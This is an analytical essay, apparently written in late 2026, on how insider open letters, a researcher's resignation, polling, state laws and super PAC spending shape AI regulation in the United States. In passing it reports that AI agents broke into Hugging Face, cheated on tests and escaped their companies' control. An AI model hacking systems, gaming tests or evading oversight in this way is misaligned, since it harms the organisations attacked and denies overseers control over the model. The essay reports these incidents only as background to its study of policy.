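| One person with threshold 0 and 99 with threshold 50, plus one extra person with threshold 0 | 2 |

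The extra person in the last two rows does the same thing in both groups, but brings in 99 others in one and nobody in the other. Speaking out early can be decisive or useless, depending on thresholds that the speaker can't see.

The threshold model can't show what happened in a real case, because nobody measures thresholds beforehand, and afterwards an analyst can choose thresholds to fit any outcome. If twenty researchers speak out in one week, each may have waited for the one before, or all twenty may have reacted separately to the same news. The model also counts every voice equally, although a chief scientist probably encourages colleagues more than a new recruit does.

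True and false warnings can both spread in a cascade, so a cascade does not show that its message is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, draws on work by Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to argue that a claim can seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Once people copy each other instead of judging for themselves, a thousand people repeating a claim may provide little more information than the first few did.

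### The letters of 2023 and 2025

The table sets out four letters by what they asked for and who signed them early on.

| Letter | Early signers | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Over 1,000 technology leaders and researchers, including Elon Musk | AI labs should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The world should treat extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
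| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Leading AI researchers and other public figures | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 employees of AI companies | The US government should support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development |

The pause letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked more of companies than the other letters did, but no major lab paused. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. He announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members working on the EU's AI Act responded that they shared the letter's core message, though not its more alarmist passages, and called for a world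 summit on AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023) was a single sentence that did not call for any specific action. The center said it was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it probably succeeded. TIME called it the most unified statement yet from the industry's leaders and scientists, and that September European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

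The British government also held the first international summit on AI safety that November, where 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Prime minister Rishi Sunak had announced the summit eight days after the statement came out. But he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement, and that private meeting may have mattered more than their signatures.

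None of those company heads signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which also came from the Future of Life Institute. Its supporters were politically broad, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The bill in Congress from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposes a ban, but a permanent one, whereas the statement would allow a ban to end. The bill came about ten months after the statement, and several alarming incidents happened in between. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the statement led to the bill.

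Of these three letters, most company leaders signed only the one that required nothing of them. The other two would have restricted their work.

### The July 2026 letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter only partly broke the pattern. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. But Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the signers asked the government to make slowing down possible later and didn't ask anyone to slow down now.

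This wording let people who disagreed about almost everything else sign the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub archive, contains the first day's list and 70 comments from signers. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but that planning one was better than improvising in a crisis. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. The letter made it common knowledge that over a thousand insiders wanted the option to slow down, but it didn't show how many wanted to use it.

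Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter's wording was far too soft. He objected that it opens by saying a better future is "not guaranteed" when experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. The blogger thezvi shares some of his frustration in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but argues that blunter language would have drawn fewer signatures. In Granovetter's terms, softer wording lowers people's thresholds for signing, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

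Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the labs all see that the others want to slow down too. The letter could provide only part of that, because its four largest groups of signers worked for American companies. Chinese researchers could learn from it what some Americans thought, but it gave Americans no similar evidence about researchers in China.

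Most employees at those companies did not sign. In a count that thezvi quotes, signers made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The rest may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names, including some at Anthropic and OpenAI. At least some of them probably expected being named to hurt them, even at companies that had endorsed the letter.

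The letter's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and the letter came out on 28 July. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the disclosure had already prompted fresh calls for curbs on AI. Some people signed because of the break-in. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it an undeniable warning sign in his comment. But the idea behind the letter was older, as Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause. So the break-in probably explains the letter's support and press coverage more than its request.

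The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the Capitol that his company had helped shape its wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He also said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Politicians in Washington had therefore heard about a break-in, the letter and Altman's private conversations within about a week, and any of these could explain what a politician did next.

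State legislators seem to have found the incidents more persuasive. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), issued on 3 September, opens with reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. In Washington, the letter's main request had made little progress by early October. *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* (Dugan) reports that the United States had dismissed calls for global governance of AI.

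### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

Posts about earlier resignations drew far fewer views. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. (Views aren't the same as people, although Lichtenberg at one point treats them as accounts.) He calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but in the passage he quotes, Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end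 of the decade, a message people are much more likely to repost.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of them would have become his to keep. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so a warning that damaged OpenAI could cost him money too. He also became famous, which may benefit him, but it's hard to see his resignation as marketing for either company.

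He revealed little about the companies' conduct. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would. More strikingly, he described almost exactly what Kuran meant by preference falsification. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

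Current employees then supported the claim under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the replies were more shocking than the resignation. The replies are also better evidence, because a company can more easily dismiss a former employee as disgruntled than someone it still trusts to run its alignment research.

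These replies may not have been a cascade, though they look like one. Hubinger had published research on deceptive AI for years and had signed the July letter, as had Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who also spoke up after Coxon's post. Neither had been hiding a general concern about AI, though Coxon may have led them to express it more bluntly and to a much larger audience. Better evidence of a cascade would be people who spoke up for the first time and said Coxon's example had persuaded them to do so.

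Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before quitting, Coxon met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told him that leaving was the right decision. The Hugging Face break-in had also weighed on Coxon before his post.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reports. Common Dreams reports that Sanders cited the insiders' warnings as proof that the federal government had to act, but that he and Casar had announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned. The resignation therefore helped Sanders argue for the bill but can't have prompted it.

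The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes further and credits the post with bringing together three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate on one piece of legislation. The order of events isn't enough to support that claim, because the senators had also had seven weeks to react to the break-in.

On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to their leaders urging them to act on AI. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) mentions both the break-in and insiders' warnings as background, but the passages it quotes from the letter mention only incidents. Two of the signers, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, had already introduced an AI safety bill in July. Insiders' warnings probably added to pressure that the break-in had created.

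The clearest political result was an invitation from New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, for Coxon to testify on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was considering bills to protect whistleblowers and create a city-run "kill switch" for AI. The council might have held the hearing without him, but it would hardly have invited an unknown researcher who had resigned quietly. At the hearing, he called for "some kind of slowdown", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026).

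Later in September, Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown of the most advanced AI work, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Amodei was already moving in this direction before Coxon resigned, having signed the July letter six weeks earlier. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns about AI risk.

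### Objections to insiders' warnings

Many people suspect that such warnings are publicity, since a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. That suspicion is reasonable for the July letter, which OpenAI helped to write and which committed no company to anything, but it is less convincing for employees who risk their jobs. Dugan notes a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. A company representative said at the New York hearing that she didn't know why the researchers were fired, and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

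Critics also say companies ask for rules and then resist them. At the same hearing, Anthropic and OpenAI representatives said their products needed regulation. But Menin said those two companies and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, as Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports. SpaceXAI did not attend even after the city subpoenaed it.

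Companies can reply that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race, but each is better off racing whatever the other does. Both will race, and both can sincerely ask for a rule that binds them equally. If a lab opposed a rule that would bind all its rivals, that would be much stronger evidence of insincerity than racing is. But no city, state or country can bind every rival, so a company can always say that it supports regulation in general and objects only to the rule being proposed.

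Critics' best evidence is that the 2023 statements led to speeches and may have contributed to summits, but did not lead to a binding American limit on AI development. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests on powerful models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* suggests that the July signers must have known their appeal to this government was futile.

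Lichtenberg suggests that the earlier warnings failed partly because few people were ready to listen. In 2023 the public had no grievance against the AI industry, whereas by September 2026 polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them. That explanation may be right, but a defender could excuse any failed letter as groundwork for a later one.

### Whether an ordinary person's post can work in the same way

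Most people have no inside knowledge of AI companies, so their fear of extinction gives a politician little evidence about the technology. But they can post first-hand accounts of what they see at work, such as a security engineer watching an AI system find a serious flaw or a teacher seeing pupils confide in chatbots. These posts are evidence about what AI does now, and only indirectly about superintelligence.

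Posting also usually requires little sacrifice. When it requires more, people who know the writer will understand that, but strangers who see the post probably won't.

Common knowledge is the most promising of the three, because it depends more on who is listening than on how many people are. People's thresholds probably depend mainly on people they know, such as colleagues, neighbours or members of the same party branch. An engineer may have seen Coxon's post and still think that nobody in her office worries about AI. If a colleague mentions being worried and she agrees, everyone else in the office has heard it from two people they know. The Facebook voting experiment fits this, because the message raised turnout only when it showed friends who had already clicked the button.

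The same post could also go unanswered, and the writer can't know in advance whether it will. An organiser can reduce that risk by collecting names privately and publishing them only once enough people have agreed, so nobody has to go first. Twenty nurses at one hospital could sign a letter to their representative this way, each knowing before publication that nineteen colleagues would be named too. The representative's office could also check that the signers work where they say they do.

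## How public opinion reaches AI law, and what stops it

Most American voters tell pollsters they want stricter rules on AI, but Congress has done little to impose them. Few voters treat AI as a priority. Opponents of regulation have money and a sympathetic president, and it is easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one.

### What voters want and how much they care

In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar had just announced. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans. The proposal combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have said yes. The sponsors hadn't published the bill's text, and opponents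 had had less than a week to argue against it.

Voters seem less willing to back a ban when they have a middle option. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation, describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Most preferred measures to make AI safe to deploy over either a ban or leaving companies alone. The two polls are compatible, since someone can prefer safeguards and still choose a ban over nothing. But a senator who wants to vote against the ban can cite the June poll as easily as Sanders can cite the September one.

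Support for the general aim is even broader. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

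These polls measure which side people take. They don't measure salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and estimates of salience depend heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. But respondents could say they were very concerned about every item on the list, and more of them said so about energy prices (74%) and the price of food and consumer goods (73%).

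AI ranks much lower when people have to choose between issues. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. About 1% gave answers that Gallup classes as the advancement of computers and technology, the nearest category to AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities shortly before the midterms.

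Most American voters who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct do not rank it among their top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, ran between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but the difference is small given how serious the belief is. A campaign that persuaded millions more people that AI could cause extinction might therefore barely change how many vote on the issue.

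The polling came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and exit polls in November suggest AI had become more important to voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites one where 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

| What pollsters asked in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
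| Very concerned about AI's role in the economy (Pew Research Center) | 50% |
| AI among the voter's top two issues (Jain) | 6% |
| Country's most important problem, in the person's own words (Gallup) | About 1% |
| AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in the vote (exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring) | 56% |

Like Pew's question, the exit poll question let people call several things important at once. It also combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike because of electricity bills. The figure therefore doesn't show that half the electorate now votes on AI safety. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit polls that the election was mainly a referendum on Trump, and that the cost of living was crucial for many of the voters who moved to the Democrats.

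### Why a large majority may not be enough

A politician who wants to win the next election cares how many votes an issue will move. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and split as in the Data for Progress poll, with 68,000 for the ban and 25,000 against. If 1% of supporters and 4% of opponents would switch their vote over it, backing the ban would gain the politician 680 votes and lose 1,000. That is a net loss of 320 votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

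Backing the ban gains votes as long as opponents are less than about 2.7 times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue (68 divided by 25). Among ordinary voters, the gap is probably not that large. But if almost nobody on either side votes on AI, the net gain or loss is close to zero, and donors, party leaders and the president matter more.

Low salience also makes inaction safe for legislators. Most bills die in committee without a recorded vote, so voters would have to follow Congress closely to learn who was responsible. A legislator can tell constituents that AI worries her, never ask the committee chair for a hearing, and face no political consequences.

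### How opinion can become law

Public opinion can influence legislators even when few people care about an issue, because legislators fear losing votes over it. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argues in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that a legislator also considers how voters would react if an opponent later drew their attention to how the legislator had voted. A legislator who blocks an AI safety bill when few voters are paying attention might face adverts about it after a disaster. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade.

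Politicians' shifts on data centres show signs of such fear. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that the governors of Pennsylvania and Illinois, Josh Shapiro and JB Pritzker, had become much tougher on data centres, reversing their earlier positions. Other possible presidential candidates said communities should be able to refuse a data centre, but did not back a moratorium. They responded to the part of the issue that voters could see from their homes, and made the smallest commitment that might satisfy those voters.

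Voters can also change policy by electing new politicians instead of persuading existing ones. The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Wiener will presumably push for AI regulation whether or not his constituents write to him. But voters weigh many issues when they choose a candidate, so his election isn't good evidence that they chose him for his views on AI.

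Politicians, like congressional aides, often misjudge public opinion. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) compared what thousands of American state politicians believed about their constituents' views with estimates from large surveys. Politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. On background checks for gun buyers, the errors were often larger than 20 percentage points. One probable cause is that conservative citizens were more likely to contact them.

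The study didn't cover AI, and it is not obvious in which direction legislators would misjudge public opinion on it. Regulation is usually a liberal cause in America, so they may underestimate support for it. They might also hear so much from worried people that they overestimate how many voters care.

Such mistakes may be harder to correct than the New Mexico experiment suggested. Legislators there voted more in line with their districts after receiving survey results. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did, and they were no more accurate afterwards. The New Mexico legislators may have paid attention because their survey concerned a budget they were about to vote on. Polling on AI is therefore probably best sent just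 before a vote, with the results in the message itself instead of behind a link.

Politicians who already want to act can also use a poll to defend doing so. A Republican who privately favours strict AI rules has to disagree with Trump to vote for them, and it helps to be able to say that 63% of Republican voters share that view. This route may matter a lot for AI because it requires neither a change of mind nor a mass movement. It is also the hardest route to detect, since the politician has good reason to describe the vote as a matter of principle.

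### Whether ordinary citizens influence policy at all

Some political scientists doubt that any of these routes matters much. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income and affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income), and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it. They also checked whether the government made the change within four years.

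The preferences of average citizens predicted policy well when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64 on a scale where the variables run from 0 to 1. When Gilens and Page also accounted for affluent citizens and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficients for affluent citizens and interest groups stayed high, at 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get what they want mostly when wealthier people want it too.

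Critics object that the preferences of average and affluent citizens were so similar, with a correlation of 0.78, that their separate influence is hard to estimate. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) ran the method on simulated data and found that it could greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens.

In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) compared how often the rich and the middle class got the policies they wanted. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%. Enns (2015) argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that the groups also tend to rank policies in the same order, so a government that follows one will often satisfy the other.

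The critics make a good case that 0.03 is too low, but they don't show that majorities usually win. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. American institutions make every change difficult, which favours people trying to block a new law over those trying to pass one. Pollsters also tend to ask about issues already in the news, so the results may overstate the public's influence on obscure ones.

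On AI, the conflict between rich and average citizens may matter less than the division within business. Gilens and Page found that interest groups had the most influence when they were on the same side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund opposition to strict AI rules, while Anthropic has funded support for them. That division gives the public a better chance of influencing AI law than it would have against a united industry.

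*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Pepper Culpepper, 2011) offers campaigners a more useful theory of when business gets its way. Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually won while the subject was obscure, because politicians relied on their expertise, journalists repeated their framing, and informal working groups made many of the decisions. Their advantage shrank when voters began to care. Culpepper's evidence comes from comparing cases, and people can disagree about how much voters cared in each one. But if he is right, online advocacy could help simply by making it harder to settle AI rules unnoticed.

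### The fight over state AI laws

Congress's attempts to override state AI laws (known as pre-emption) fit Culpepper's theory well. In May 2025, the House passed by one vote a huge budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later posted that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it, which would have defeated it. At that stage, even a member of the majority party could miss a provision that would have set AI policy for a decade.

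Opposition then grew quickly. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* reports that 59% of voters opposed the moratorium and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's safety online, led 77 organisations in urging congressional leaders to reject it. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and hundreds of state legislators objected too. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

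That margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer. She then withdrew, saying it didn't do enough to protect children and artists. After that, the moratorium was clearly going to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. A vote a day earlier might have been close. State officials defending their own powers, child-safety groups and Tennessee's music industry probably mattered more than the general public, although polls like Common Sense Media's made it easier for Republicans to side with those groups.

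Supporters of pre-emption tried again that November, when Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In a poll by Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose pre-emption (Demand Progress, *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*). Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, avoided taking a position. Common Dreams reports that 61% of Democratic voters said they would be less likely to support a Democrat who backed such a bill.

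Voters' answers to this last kind of question are a poor guide to how they vote. Someone who dislikes pre-emption can say "less likely" to register disapproval and still vote for their usual party. Jeffries may have guessed this. His silence did not defeat the voters who wanted him to speak, because Congress left pre-emption out of the defence bill anyway.

After that, the administration tried to weaken state laws without a new statute. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

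The order may already have had some influence. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Connecticut enacted a broad AI law that same month, even though the technology trade group CCIA had asked for a veto. Trade groups can fight individual bills like this in every state, but doing so is expensive. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

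Proposals in Congress have shifted towards leaving states more power to regulate AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would remain in force.

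That was 16 days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Their victory is the most likely explanation, since Trahan no longer needed as much Republican support. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If the Democrats' victory does explain the changes, voters influenced the bill by choosing which party would control Congress, mostly for reasons unrelated to pre-emption.

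### California and New York

California's SB 1047 shows that a popular, well-publicized bill can still fail. In 2024, Wiener proposed that developers of models costing more than $100 million to train should write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The legislature passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it regulated models by size instead of by how risky their use was.

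Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 had polls to support them. Surveys by the AI Policy Institute found majorities for the bill, while one for the California Chamber of Commerce found 28% support. The chamber's question included the claim that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats. Few Californians could have checked that claim, and Newsom had little reason to think many of them would punish him for signing or vetoing the bill. But he also heard from people who followed it closely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic gave it qualified support, and many AI researchers and Hollywood actors urged him to sign it.

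Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Polls favoured regulation in both years, so a change in public opinion probably doesn't explain why he signed. The new bill required less of developers, Anthropic endorsed it, and it drew on a report from experts whom Newsom had recruited when he vetoed the first one.

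Public pressure may still have helped indirectly. Newsom probably wouldn't have announced an expert group if he had expected his veto of SB 1047 to go unnoticed. If so, the campaign made it awkward for him to veto the bill and then do nothing. This is impossible to confirm, because he might have wanted an AI law of his own anyway.

The main terms of New York's RAISE Act were settled after the public legislative process had ended. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language based on California's SB 53. The new text dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum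 fine to $3 million. New York kept one stricter rule, which gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Culpepper's theory describes this bargaining well. Legislators voted on the stronger bill in public. The governor's office negotiated the weaker one in private over the following months, when companies could argue about particular clauses and most supporters didn't know which ones were at risk. A campaign that declares victory when a bill passes the legislature may stop pushing when the text is most likely to change. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

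### The superintelligence ban in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has had plenty of publicity but is unlikely to become law soon. In its 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office justified the bill mainly by citing the Hugging Face break-in and companies' admissions that they had lost control of AI agents. The announcement doesn't mention petitions or letters from constituents. A politician might leave those out even if they mattered, but the incidents are enough to explain the timing.

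*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a much lower bar than the word usually implies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people or modifying their own functions. Companies could argue that existing models already do some of this. The 68% who supported the ban in September may not have had such systems in mind, and opponents would point that out if the bill came to a vote.

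Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, called for a more measured approach, though it praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously.

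The Democrats' victory improved those odds, but not by enough. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so even if the Democrats all agreed, they would need four Republicans. Trump would presumably veto the bill, because he has denounced what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and says America must win the race to superintelligence. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If every member voted, even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

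Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill could matter even if it doesn't pass. Campaigners can use its list of co-sponsors to see whom to work with, and proposing a ban on superintelligence may make mandatory audits look moderate by comparison. But it might also make audits look like the start of a ban, and nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

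### Super PACs and paid influencers

Opponents of regulation use the same routes as its supporters, and they try to make politicians fear them. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC focused on AI, wants light federal rules. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that it raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates who want more oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

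NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their records soon after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races uncalled) | 10 |

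On these figures, Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, but these rates are weak evidence of which group had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and then largely stopped. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

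Concentrating on primaries made sense. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. In a primary they can't rely on party, and many know little about the candidates, so adverts can persuade more of them.

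The best-known test was the June primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, but he lost, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Voters may simply have preferred another candidate. Leading the Future could still present his loss as a warning to any legislator thinking of writing an AI law.

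The victory also hurt the winners. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected strongly after the race, and that Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in South Carolina, two committees on the industry's side spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

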